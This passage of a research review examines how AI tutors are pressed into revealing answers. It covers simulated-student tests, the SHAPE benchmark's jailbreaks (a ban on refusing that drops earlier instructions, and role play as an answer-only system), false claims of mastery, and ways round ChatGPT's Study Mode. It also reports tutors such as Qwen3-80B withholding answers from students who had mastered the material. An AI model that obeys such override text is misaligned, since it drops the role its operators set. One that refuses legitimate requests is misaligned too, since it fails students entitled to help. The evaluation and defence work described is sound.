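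Six of the tutors were fairly small models that anyone can download. Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B were general-purpose models ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training). Other researchers had trained TutorRL-7B, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM specifically to teach. Qwen-72B and GPT-5 took part in fewer tests.

A conversation ended as soon as either the tutor or the student stated the answer. Zhao and colleagues don't give a maximum length, but some conversations ran well past ten turns (a turn is one student message and the tutor's reply). They ran each of the main tests three times and averaged the results. The judge model's decisions about tutors agreed well with those of two people, but this check covered only 30 examples.

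### Six ways of pressing

For the first test, the researchers wrote a fixed list of messages for each of six techniques. The simulated student sent messages from the list at random, regardless of what the tutor had just written. The table shows the average leakage rate across the six smaller tutors, with the researchers' name for a technique in brackets where it differs from the one used here.

| Technique | What the student does | Mean leakage |
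|---|---|---|
| False context (contextual manipulation) | Invents a fact or situation that makes giving the answer seem necessary | 74% |
| Rapport (interpersonal influence) | Uses warmth, trust or praise to encourage the tutor to answer | 67% |
| Reframing (request shaping) | Presents the answer as a reasonable next step in the lesson | 66% |
| Deliberate wrong answer | States a wrong answer so that the tutor will correct it | 64% |
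| Direct request | Demands the answer outright | 50% |
| Emotional pressure (emotional threat) | Pleads distress, urgency or bad consequences | 47% |

Role play, another everyday way of pressing a tutor, isn't one of the six.

The leak rate for direct requests averaged 50%, but Qwen-32B leaked in only 6% of these conversations and Llama-8B in 11%, while the other four tutors leaked in 58% to 80%. When the student supplied a false context instead, Qwen-32B's rate was 71% and Llama-8B's was 51%. A developer who tested Qwen-32B only with direct requests would have concluded that it rarely leaks. The two approaches may differ because the system prompt forbids giving the answer on demand, whereas an invented teaching reason makes disclosure look like part of the tutor's job.

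A deliberate wrong answer works differently, because correcting mistakes is part of a tutor's job. In one of the researchers' sample conversations, the student has to divide 3,000 by 50 and insists on a wrong number. The tutor points out the error and adds that 50 times 60 is 3,000, which gives the student the answer.

Across all six techniques, Llama-8B leaked least often (40%) and Qwen-7B and TutorRL-7B most often (75% each). The paper also reports how many turns passed before each leak, averaging 5.1 for false context and 9.7 for emotional pressure. These averages don't measure how long tutors hold out overall, because they leave out every conversation in which the tutor never leaked the answer. When the researchers added a defence to Qwen-32B, leakage fell from 46% of conversations to 2%, but the average number of turns before a leak also fell, from 10.0 to 8.4. In another test, an average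 of exactly five turns seems to come from a single leak in 720 conversations.

### Students who solve the problem instead

Zhao and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen-7B, as the student, because a fixed list of messages can't respond to the tutor. They told the model the answer, instructed it to do everything possible to make the tutor reveal that answer, and forbade it from stating the answer itself. They expected it to adapt its pressure to each of the tutor's replies, but it often did the exercise instead.

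In one sample conversation, the student works on a math problem in which a man buys a ring for $10,000, buys his wife another for twice as much, and sells the first for half its value. The student asked for the price of the second ring, then for the total minus the $5,000 from the sale. The tutor wrote out $10,000 + $20,000 and told the student to subtract the $5,000. The student replied $25,000 and asked whether that was right. The study counts this as the student finding the answer, although the tutor had set up nearly the whole calculation.

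With the three ordinary tutors, the student stated the answer in 61% to 75% of conversations, and the tutor leaked it in 4% to 14%. These leakage rates understate what a determined student could get, because each conversation stopped once the student had stated the answer, which left the tutor no further chance to leak it.

The researchers tried several ways to keep the simulated student on task, including having a second model remove the answer from the student's messages. Training the student model on conversations full of requests for the answer worked best. The trained student hardly ever stated the answer itself, and answer leakage from the ordinary tutors rose to between 34% and 82%.

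| Tutor | Student states the answer (plainly prompted student) | Tutor leaks (plainly prompted student) | Tutor leaks (fixed messages) | Tutor leaks (student trained to press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 64% | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen-32B | 75% | 4% | 46% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 61% | 14% | 75% | 82% |
| SocraticLM | 37% | 34% | 64% | 70% |
| MathDial-SFT | 18% | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| TutorRL-7B | 66% | 17% | 75% | 83% |

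A rough correction is to leave out the conversations in which the student stated the answer first. In the remaining conversations, Llama-8B gave the answer to the plainly prompted student about 28% of the time and to the trained student about 35% of the time, which is not a big difference. Qwen-32B gave it to the plainly prompted student about 17% of the time and to the trained student about 72% of the time, so the trained student was much more persuasive with that model.

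Results from programming exercises support this explanation. The plainly prompted student never produced a solution itself, apparently because the tasks were harder. Qwen-7B leaked in 76% of these conversations, compared with 14% in mathematics. A leak here meant a complete program that passed the exercise's tests, so the figure doesn't depend on a judge model. In one conversation, the tutor wrote that it couldn't give the final answer, then printed the whole function in the same reply.

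Neither kind of simulated student represents a typical class. The trained student never gets interested in the problem and never gives up early, whereas the real students on StemChat followed the chatbot more than they steered it. The plainly prompted model is more like a student who presses for a while and then does the step. Results from the trained student show what persistent pressing can get from these tutors, but not how often real students would try it.

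### Tutors trained to teach

The three specialised tutors did no better than the ordinary models, even though their developers had trained them to guide students. When the simulated student was plainly prompted, SocraticLM and MathDial-SFT leaked the answer more than twice as often as any ordinary tutor.

TutorRL-7B provides the clearest test because it started as Qwen-7B, which is also in the table. Its developers used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make it helpful without giving away answers. Under pressure, it leaked about as often as Qwen-7B. Both leaked 75% of the time with the fixed messages, and with the trained student TutorRL-7B leaked 83% of the time and Qwen-7B 82%. In the conversations that leaked with the fixed messages, TutorRL-7B lasted longer before leaking, an average of 7.8 turns compared with 5.5 for Qwen-7B.

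Developers trained MathDial-SFT on tutoring dialogues collected partly because ChatGPT had disclosed solutions in 66% of interactions in an earlier test, and SocraticLM on dialogues built around guiding questions. The comparison didn't include versions of these models without this training, so it can't show whether the training reduced or increased leakage. When SocraticLM leaked, it did so after only two or three turns on average, which suggests that it often failed to follow the instruction at all, rather than leaking only after repeated requests.

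These results probably arose because the training dialogues concentrated on students who wanted to learn. A model can learn to ask good questions from such dialogues without learning what to do when a student refuses to answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that tests of tutors also usually assume that students want to learn.

### Two defences

The researchers tested two ways of making the tutors withhold answers more reliably. In the first, the tutor writes out its reasoning about how to guide the student before it writes the reply, and the student sees only the reply. The second is the outside check, in which another model rewrites any draft that contains the answer. With the student trained to press, leakage rates were:

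| Tutor | No defence | Second model rewrites leaks | Tutor reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 61% | 38% |

Both defences nearly eliminated leakage in three of the tutors, but Qwen-7B still leaked often. Zhao and colleagues think the defences depend on how well a model can reason about its reply and remove the answer from it. Size alone doesn't predict how well the defences work, since Llama-8B is almost as small as Qwen-7B and did far better. Without a defence, Qwen-72B also leaked more often than Qwen-32B.

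Reasoning first was at least as effective as rewriting in this table, and it's simpler because it needs no extra models. In programming, it also cut Qwen-7B's leak rate with the trained student from 88% to 41%. Programming tutors can also leak answers gradually, because hints written as code fragments can add up to a complete program.

The figures for rewriting may be too favourable. The same judge appears to trigger the rewrites and score the conversations, so any leak it misses is neither rewritten nor counted. More importantly, the researchers didn't assess the quality of the hints. A tutor that answered every message with "try again" would have a leakage rate of zero. The guidance probably remained usable, since the plainly prompted student reached the answer itself about as often with the defences as without them, but this evidence is limited because that student had known the answer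 from the start.

In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) treats refusing honest students as a failure too, because they may leave for an unrestricted chatbot. The tutor serves two university programming courses. Ordinary software uses the student's progress records to limit how much help each reply may give. It never reads the student's messages, so a persuasive message can't raise the limit. A separate program removes solution code, and a second model checks risky replies without seeing what the student wrote, so the student can't influence it directly.

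Pisan tested the tutor with four scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding code, one made false claims about what was allowed, and one tried to override the instructions. Pisan required at least 95% of replies under pressure to stay within the limit. The checker could ask for a rewrite of no more than 5% of replies to honest requests involving code, and could block none of them. After each fault was fixed, a subtler one appeared. For example, once the tutor had stopped giving whole solutions, it still named the exact bug. The final version met every target. But Pisan had also used scripted students to find the faults that needed fixing, so the tutor might do worse with real students who press in other ways.

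### GPT-5 and hints that give the answer away

Without either defence, GPT-5 leaked answers much less often than the smaller models. Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the trained student, to save money, and report leakage of 4.58%. They describe this as a share of responses, but it matches 11 conversations out of 240, so it's probably comparable with the other rates. The low rate suggests that results from small models overstate how easily a student could get an explicit answer from a tutor built on a leading model.

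However, GPT-5 sometimes gave hints that left nothing to work out. In one conversation it told the student that the answer was a whole number between 9 and 11, which could only be 10. The researchers didn't count this as a leak because the tutor hadn't stated the answer.

The digit-matching filter would miss such a hint, as well as an answer spelled out in words, so all the leakage rates in the study measure only explicit disclosure. The rates would be higher under the broader definitions that also forbid giving away the decisive step, and perhaps much higher for a model like GPT-5 that avoids stating the number but explains almost everything else.

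### What persistence adds

Even a low leakage rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If each turn leaks with probability p, and turns are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n turns is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tutor has a 5% chance of leaking the answer on each turn, the chance that it never leaks over ten turns is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A student who asks ten times therefore has about a 40% chance of getting the answer, and one who asks 20 times has a 64% chance.

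Real turns aren't independent, because each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next one. In another sample conversation, the problem is about a man who catches 8 fish, then 12 more than that, then 60% more than his second catch. The student works out the second catch, 20, but then asks for the total instead of answering the next question. The tutor lists 8, 20 and 32, as if it and the student had already worked out the 32 together, and asks the student to add them. When the student asks again, the tutor adds them and gives 60. Once the tutor had given away the third number, it had only the addition left to withhold, so the second request was more likely to succeed than the first.

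Dependence between turns can also lower the student's chances. A model that has refused several times may keep refusing, and some tutors or problems may withstand pressure much better than others. Suppose half of all conversations can never leak the answer and the other half have a 10% chance of leaking it on each turn. The average chance on the first turn is still 5%, but only about 33% of conversations leak within ten turns, compared with 40% if every conversation had a 5% chance on each turn. The calculation that treats turns as independent therefore shows that tests that ask only once can understate leakage, but it can't predict a real tutor's leakage rate.

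Starting a new chat removes the earlier refusals and any partial solution, so repeated attempts in new chats are probably closer to independent than repeated requests in the same chat. Message limits, like those at Ashoka University, reduce the number of attempts in either case.

### One question and longer conversations

SafeTutors, the benchmark by Hazra and colleagues, has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one conversation, the scripted student asks for clarification of a word problem about socks, then requests a step-by-step explanation, and finally tells the tutor to solve it.

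The rise from 17.7% to 77.8% reported earlier is for one of the benchmark's 11 categories of harm. That category covers excessive trust in the tutor, loss of control over one's own learning, and emotional attachment, so the rise doesn't show how much more often tutors gave away answers. The judge models also marked a conversation as harmful if the problem occurred at any point. If each turn had an independent 17.7% chance of harm, between 62% and 79% of conversations of this length would contain some. Much of the rise could therefore come from the extra turns, without any change in the tutor's behavior from turn to turn.

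The judges also worked from different instructions in the two formats. For single questions, the instructions listed many general faults, such as giving the final answer without guidance, whichever category of harm the judge was supposed to assess. This may help explain why the average rate of misinformation apparently fell from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in longer conversations. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context made the tutors more accurate, but the difference in instructions makes it hard to know.

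Comparing models within each format avoids this problem. The category closest to answer leakage is "behavioral and inquiry risk", which includes doing an assignment for the student and letting them get the answer without thinking. The table gives the rate for GPT-5-mini and the simple average of the published rates for the ten open models.

| Subject | Open models, single question | GPT-5-mini, single question | Open models, conversation | GPT-5-mini, conversation |
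|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 75% | 16% | 79% | 76% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 26% | 79% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 50% | 83% | 90% |

GPT-5-mini did much better than the open models on single questions but had no clear advantage in longer conversations. The rates for longer conversations are based on fairly few cases, about 85 per subject and category on average, but the pattern is the same in all three subjects. A good score on single questions therefore does little to predict how a tutor will respond to a student who keeps pressing.

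The benchmark directly counts disclosed answers only for single questions, where the open models gave away the final answer or a key step in about 14% to 38% of replies. Hazra and colleagues don't mention telling the models to withhold answers, so these replies aren't necessarily leaks in the strict sense.

They also report that students showed learning in only about 5% to 13% of the longer conversations. This is weak evidence about the tutors, because the student's messages were apparently written in advance. A student scripted to say "I'm stuck" in the fifth message will say it no matter how good the tutor's fourth explanation was.

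## Role play and bans on refusing: the SHAPE benchmark

The tests with simulated students counted every disclosed answer as a failure, even if the student already knew how to do the problem. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a linear algebra benchmark, instead checks whether a tutor withholds the answer from students who aren't ready for it and gives it to students who are. Zhao and Yu's group, based mainly at New York University Shanghai, is separate from Zhao, Knežević and Käser, who ran the earlier tests.

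### When a student may have the answer

Under the SHAPE rule, a tutor may solve the problem only if the student has mastered every concept the problem needs, including the prerequisites of those concepts. As a formula:

g(q, s) = m(v₁) × m(v₂) × … × m(vₙ)

Here q is the question, s is the set of concepts the student has mastered, and v₁ to vₙ are the concepts the question needs. Each m is 1 if the student has mastered the matching concept and 0 if not. If g is 1, the tutor may give the answer. If the student is missing any needed concept, g is 0 and the tutor should teach.

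The sample question in MAPS-research's *SHAPE*, the page with the benchmark's code and data, asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix, with the answer 2 and 3. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which the matrix stretches some vector by a factor of λ without turning it off its line. One matrix with these eigenvalues has the rows (4, 1) and (−2, 1). To find them, a student subtracts λ from the two diagonal entries and takes the determinant, a single number calculated from the entries of a square matrix:

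(4 − λ)(1 − λ) − (1)(−2) = λ² − 5λ + 6

This expression is called the characteristic polynomial, and it equals zero when λ is 2 or 3.

Suppose a student can subtract matrices but has never learned determinants, and so can't have mastered characteristic polynomials or this way of finding eigenvalues. With the four concepts in that order, g = 1 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0, so the tutor shouldn't give the answer, 2 and 3. It should start with determinants, the only missing concept whose prerequisites the student already has, and might ask how to calculate the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix. If a classmate has mastered all four concepts, g = 1 and the tutor can give the answer immediately.

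### The student-question pairs and the three scores

Zhao and colleagues made a graph of 211 linear algebra concepts, with arrows from each concept to those that build on it. They chose 1,786 problems that a small model, Llama-8B, solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which left out very easy and very hard ones. Two larger models listed the concepts each solution used, and the researchers settled any disagreements by hand.

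Most problems use three concepts. A student may or may not know each one, so a three-concept problem has eight possible students. The researchers removed combinations in which a student knew an advanced concept but not its prerequisite, which left 9,087 of the 12,238 student-question pairs.

Their claim that these pairs cover every relevant state of knowledge seems too strong. Their method varies only the concepts listed for a problem and assumes the student knows everything those concepts build on. The sample question lists eigenvalues and the characteristic polynomial, but not determinants, so its pairs wouldn't include the student in the example, even though the rule applies to that student.

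Each reply counts towards one or two of three scores:

- **Safety** is the share of students with a gap from whom the tutor withheld the solution.
- **Helpfulness** is the share of students without a gap to whom the tutor gave a solution, right or wrong.
- **Pedagogy** is the share of the safe replies that also asked about a concept the student was missing.

SHAPE's safety score measures how often a tutor withholds the answer from students who shouldn't have it, so a score of 90% means that the tutor leaked the answer to 10% of them. Only a direct solution counts as a leak, so a hint that leaves almost nothing to work out would probably count as safe. GPT-5 graded the replies, with some manual checks. It was also one of the models tested and had helped label the problems, which may have favoured it.

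The main tests used 200 randomly chosen pairs out of 9,087, and the researchers repeated the tests with different random samples. Each test consisted of one student message and one reply.

### Two prepared requests

The system prompt instructed each model to give the answer directly if the student had mastered every concept, and otherwise to ask one small question at a time. It also specified which concepts the student knew and which were missing, so the model had the information it needed to apply this rule.

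Zhao and colleagues compared a plain question with the same question preceded by each of two pedagogical jailbreaks. The first, refusal suppression, forbids the tutor to refuse and tells it to drop its earlier instructions, always give the final answer, and never ask the student for anything. The second is a role play in which the tutor becomes a system that only produces answers and is being tested on its accuracy. In the same message, the student claims to be a mathematics teacher who already knows the concepts. Because this jailbreak combines role play with a false context and a false claim of mastery, the effect of the role play alone can't be determined from its results.

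Both texts are longer and more elaborate than the pleas students usually type. A student would be more likely to copy one from a classmate or a website than write it, but using it takes no technical skill.

The researchers think such requests work because withholding answers conflicts with doing what the student asks. Refusal training mostly concerns harmful content, so it gives little protection here. As evidence, they found that disguising the request in a code, a trick that general safety training already covers, mostly failed.

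### How often the models withheld the answer

The table gives the safety scores. "Plain" means that the student sent only the question.

| Model | Plain | Ban on refusing | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 82% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 90% | 74% |
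| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93% | 90% | 31% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| EduChat-32B | 89% | 7% | 6% |
| SocraticLM | 5% | 6% | 2% |

When students asked plainly, Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld the answer more reliably than GPT-5. Under role play, however, Gemini gave the answer to 96% of the students who shouldn't have received it, compared with 26% for GPT-5.

Larger models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 resisted role play better than its smaller versions, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Perhaps more capable models follow a student's elaborate instructions more faithfully, but the study didn't test this.

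SocraticLM, a model trained for tutoring, had the smallest drop under the more damaging of the two requests, less than 3 points. This doesn't show robustness, because the model withheld the answer only 5% of the time even when students asked plainly. Its percentages correspond to 7 of 147 students when they asked plainly and 3 under role play. It also often gave away the answer when simulated students pressed it repeatedly.

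Zhao and colleagues also tried four other kinds of request on five of the models. Role play remained the most effective for all but Claude Opus 4.5. When told how to reply, for example without asking questions or within a length limit, that model withheld the answer only 6% of the time, compared with 24% under role play. Ordinary students could easily write such an instruction, but it had little effect on the three Gemini models, which still withheld the answer at least 90% of the time. Emotional pressure lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate to 39%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both stayed at 84%.

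These figures are for models given the researchers' own prompt. The researchers couldn't test Google's and OpenAI's tutoring products this way, so they adapted Google's published tutoring instructions and a circulating prompt said to resemble ChatGPT's Study Mode.

### Withholding the answer from students who have earned it

The helpfulness scores show which models were safe only because they withheld nearly everything. The next table shows how often the models withheld the solution after a plain question.

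| Model | From students with a gap | From students with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 82% |
| EduChat-32B | 89% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0% |

Qwen3-80B treated the two kinds of student alike, withholding the answer from nearly everyone after a plain question and giving it to nearly everyone under role play. That is the only reason its helpfulness rose from 1% to 100% under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5's fairly good safety score under role play also looks less impressive beside its helpfulness score of 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did apply the rule after a plain question.

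Zhao and colleagues argue that this excessive caution does harm, because questions about material a student has already mastered take time away from what the student still has to learn. A student may also have a good reason to want the answer, such as checking a result or skipping a routine calculation inside a harder problem.

Pisan agrees that a tutor can withhold too much, but his programming tutor uses mastery in the opposite way. Weaker students may get more help, while stronger students get less so that they have to struggle productively. No student gets a full solution unless the instructor allows it. In the eigenvalue example, the classmate who knows everything would get the answer under the SHAPE rule, and the student who hasn't mastered determinants would not. Under Pisan's rule, the student who hasn't mastered determinants could get more detailed hints than the classmate.

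The two rules partly serve different purposes. If a student only needs the eigenvalues to continue with a longer problem, there is little reason to make them repeat a method they know. If the problem is graded homework, a student who knows every concept may still need practice in combining them, and the teacher presumably wants the student's own work. The SHAPE rule is the same whether or not the problem is homework. It also withholds solutions from the students who may want them most, since the weakest students in the "See Solution" study were the most likely to view all three. Neither study measured learning, so there is no direct evidence about which rule helps students learn more.

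Pisan's early tests show that limiting help for strong students can interfere with honest requests. At first, the checking model asked for changes to 43% of the replies to such requests, partly because the limit for students with high mastery was too low to allow a useful debugging hint. Pisan raised the limit for students who showed their code, and after further fixes the rate fell to 0%. Each round had only about two dozen scripted turns.

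### Choosing to teach or solve before writing the reply

In the ordinary set-up, the same model reads the student's message, decides whether the student may have the answer and writes the reply. A persuasive message can influence all three. Zhao and colleagues propose a pipeline that makes the decision separately:

1. A model breaks the problem into one to six steps and names the concept behind each.
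2. Ordinary software compares those concepts with the student's record.
3. If nothing is missing, the software sends the question to a model instructed to solve it. If something is missing, the question goes to a model instructed to teach, along with the list of gaps.

For the eigenvalue problem, the software would find that the student hasn't mastered the characteristic polynomial and would choose teaching, whatever role the student had asked the tutor to play. But every model in the pipeline still reads the whole message, including the jailbreak. The first model could list the wrong concepts, and the teaching model could follow the jailbreak and solve the problem.

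The table compares safety with and without the pipeline. The first two columns of figures use whichever of the two main jailbreaks worked better.

| Model | Jailbreak, no pipeline | Jailbreak, pipeline | Plain, no pipeline | Plain, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 77% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 39% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12% | 91% | 100% | 94% |
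| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 88% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 74% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 63% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1% | 90% | 87% |

By moving the decision out of the model, the pipeline made most of the models much harder to get round. It also solved the problem of excessive caution. When students who had mastered the material asked a plain question, every model now gave all of them the solution.

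The pipeline did little for the two smaller Qwen models, which Zhao and colleagues suspect are too poor at following instructions. Role play still got answers out of Gemini 2.5 Flash most of the time, and the pipeline didn't change that model's score under emotional pressure. In these cases the software had presumably chosen teaching correctly, but the teaching model solved the problem anyway. Checking the finished reply, as Pisan's and Kadir's designs do, might catch some of these leaks.

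Pedagogy scores fell for some models with the pipeline, partly because the score counts only safe replies. Under role play, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82% without the pipeline to 69% with it. But without the pipeline, only 24% of its replies to students with a gap were safe, so about 20% of those students got useful guidance, compared with about 63% with the pipeline. When students asked a plain question, that share fell from about 74% to 67% with the pipeline, so the pipeline may have made the model's ordinary teaching slightly worse.

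Safety after a plain question also fell for most models, by as much as 16 points for GPT-5 nano, possibly because a model that used to withhold everything now solves a problem whenever the first step misses a gap. The smaller differences could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues describe three runs of each test, but nearly all the pipeline percentages match a single run with 142 students who had a gap. In a single run of that size, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

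The pipeline adds a modest amount of computing. An average exchange used 1,135 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) with the pipeline and 943 without it, an increase of 20%. The student also has to wait for one model to finish before the next can start. For a school, the bigger burden would probably be drawing up a concept graph for each subject and keeping an accurate record of what each student knows. Zhao and colleagues chose linear algebra because its concepts build on each other in a clear order, and they doubt that such a graph would suit philosophy.

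### Can a student get through by claiming mastery?

Since the rule depends on mastery, a student might claim to know everything. Zhao and colleagues tested this without the pipeline, on models whose system prompts listed the student's true gaps. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly affected, with its score falling from 94% to 74%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed by about a point or less. GPT-5 scored 92% with the claim. The paper compares this with a score of 100% without it, but gives that score as 91% in its main results, so the claim may have had no effect on GPT-5.

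A false claim may work better over a longer conversation. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated student press Qwen3-8B for up to 16 turns on each of 100 mathematics problems. They counted a "collapse" when the tutor stopped guiding the student by giving the answer, explaining too much or dropping its role. Claims of mastery led to collapse in 36% of conversations, attempts to change the tutor's role in 34%, and repeated direct requests in 68%. Successful claims took about four turns on average, compared with about eight for successful direct requests.

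This ranking differs from SHAPE's, where a plain question rarely got the answer and role play usually did. The SHAPE role play was a long prepared text sent once, whereas the student in Shao and colleagues' study kept trying, and persistence seems to help direct requests most. The two studies also used different models and definitions of failure, so they don't show which approach works best in general.

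A student's false claim about their record shouldn't change the SHAPE pipeline's decision, because the software checks the record and ignores the claim. Zhao and colleagues don't report a test of this. Kadir tested a similar gate, which releases a worked answer only with permission from a teacher or the platform. It rejected all 20 requests in which students only claimed to have permission and all 20 with permission for a different problem. It accepted all 20 requests with valid permission.

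The record is harder to protect. In the benchmark it is correct by definition, but a real tutor has to estimate what a student knows from past work. If the tutor relies on what students say in the chat, a false claim can enter the record and later lead the tutor to give direct solutions. A student could also appear to have mastered the material by copying answers to practice exercises from another chatbot. An honest student who learned determinants elsewhere may have no record of it and be refused direct solutions.

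### Newer models

All the commercial models in the SHAPE tests date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, and MAPS-research lists only the models originally tested. The 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore not a reliable estimate for a current Gemini model, which could be much better or just as easy to persuade.

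Kadir's study of Gemini 3.5 is the closest substitute, but it used different problems and a stricter definition of leakage. The study ran 480 scripted attacks of 12 types. The share of attacks flagged by a majority of the judge models fell from 9% to 2% when a check could replace the tutor's replies.

Those rates may be low partly because the judge models missed leaks. Three people rated a sample of the conversations, and at least two of them found leakage in 27% of those without the check and 13% of those with it. The judge models had flagged only about a tenth of the conversations that this majority considered leaks. A rerun of SHAPE on current models would need more human grading than the original to avoid the same problem.

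## ChatGPT's Study Mode and ChatGPT for Teens

Zhao and colleagues could not run the SHAPE tests directly on Study Mode, OpenAI's tutoring product, in which ChatGPT replies with hints and guiding questions instead of a solution. OpenAI released Study Mode in July 2025 and built it from system instructions to the model. Students could switch it off at any time. In August 2026 the company made Study Mode a central part of ChatGPT for Teens, its version for 13- to 17-year-olds. Teenagers can still leave the mode easily, including with a button that OpenAI added.

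### How the teen version works

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of prompts, settings and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for some accounts, rather than a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), users are moved into it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The software bases its estimate on signals such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Adults whom it misjudges can prove their age through an outside company.

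On launch day, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Study Mode is not the default, even for teenagers. Students can turn it on in the settings or by typing "@study" at the start of a message. ChatGPT for Teens adds two features that steer students towards Study Mode.

If a student uploads a worksheet and asks ChatGPT to complete it, ChatGPT may detect an attempt to shortcut the assignment and show a homework reminder. The reminder suggests working through the worksheet in Study Mode, but the student can decline.

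The second is Study Hours, a schedule of times when new chats start in Study Mode. During those hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message the student writes. A teenager or a parent with a linked account can set the schedule. The link is voluntary, and the teenager can end it at any time.

### A few people try it out

Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) is a college writing teacher's account of trying Study Mode before the teen version existed. When ChatGPT asked for 0.000084 in scientific notation, the teacher deliberately answered 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ (the correct answer is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵). ChatGPT identified the mistake and explained step by step how to correct it.

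Study Mode did much more of the work on an essay about whether social media is good or bad for society. It first declined to write the essay. Once the teacher chose the negative side, it listed common criticisms to pick from and supplied a thesis statement with three blanks. The teacher then submitted a rough opening paragraph, and ChatGPT returned a polished version as an "example" that a student could have pasted into the essay. The teacher hadn't demanded a rewrite or used any trick. CS50's duck had a similar weakness, since its "basic example" was often a full answer.

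Weldon (2026), in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, reports what two people told EdSurge, an education news site, about trying the teen version. A school principal asked for a study guide to the novel *Of Mice and Men* and got questions about the characters and the meaning of events. An eleventh-grader practising Spanish liked the step-by-step teaching, but found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped following the style she had asked for as a conversation got longer. Liffiton and colleagues had expected that kind of drift when they designed CodeHelp to treat every question separately. Neither user seems to have pressed for a homework answer.

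Brian X. Chen (2026), in *उपयोगिता के साथ जुड़े जोखिम*, a Hindi version of his New York Times column, describes giving homework questions to the teen version of ChatGPT. It offered him a choice between an explanation and direct answers. He chose direct answers, and it solved every question within seconds. When he asked it to explain some chemistry equations step by step, it helped him reach the answers himself.

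These reports come from four people who had a handful of chats each, and none of them counted how often ChatGPT gave an answer. The reports show that Study Mode can guide a student well and can also write part of an essay, but not how often it does either.

### Common Sense Media's homework tests

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, ran a larger test. *ChatGPT for Teens*, which it published on 7 October 2026, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the launch, when teenagers still had the earlier version of ChatGPT, and half afterwards.

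Most of the review covers other topics, such as how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in a mental-health crisis. To test homework help, the testers used one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, and another registered to a 17-year-old and not linked to a parent. They gave each account 40 assignments before the launch and repeated the test afterwards. That makes at least 160 homework requests, or about 4% of all prompts, and more if the runs with Study Mode on were separate.

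Common Sense Media describes only two assignments, an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing task, so the testers seem to have used each more than once. They attached the file and simply asked ChatGPT to complete it. The table shows the ways they found to get round Study Mode after the launch, along with a test of age estimation.

| Way round Study Mode | What the student does | Result |
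|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Ignores the homework reminder | Reminder in 91% of runs; ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |
| Pop-up in Study Mode | Chooses "Show me the answer" | Pop-up in 43% of responses on the younger account and 90% on the older; ChatGPT occasionally still declined to do the whole assignment |
| Study Hours | Deletes "@study" once in each chat | ChatGPT completed every assignment |
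| Adult account | Gives a false age when signing up | No test account moved to the teen version |

ChatGPT was good at detecting these blunt requests, but its homework reminder never stopped the testers from getting the work done. The testers were trying to get the assignment completed, whereas a real student might accept the suggestion. In the university lab with the "See Solution" button, half the students never pressed it. The 91% therefore measures how well ChatGPT detects a request for finished homework, not how many teenagers change their minds when they see the reminder.

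Before the launch, ChatGPT had completed only about 80% of the assignments. The rise to 100% is probably too large to be chance, but it does not show that the teen version or the reminder made ChatGPT more willing to do homework. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

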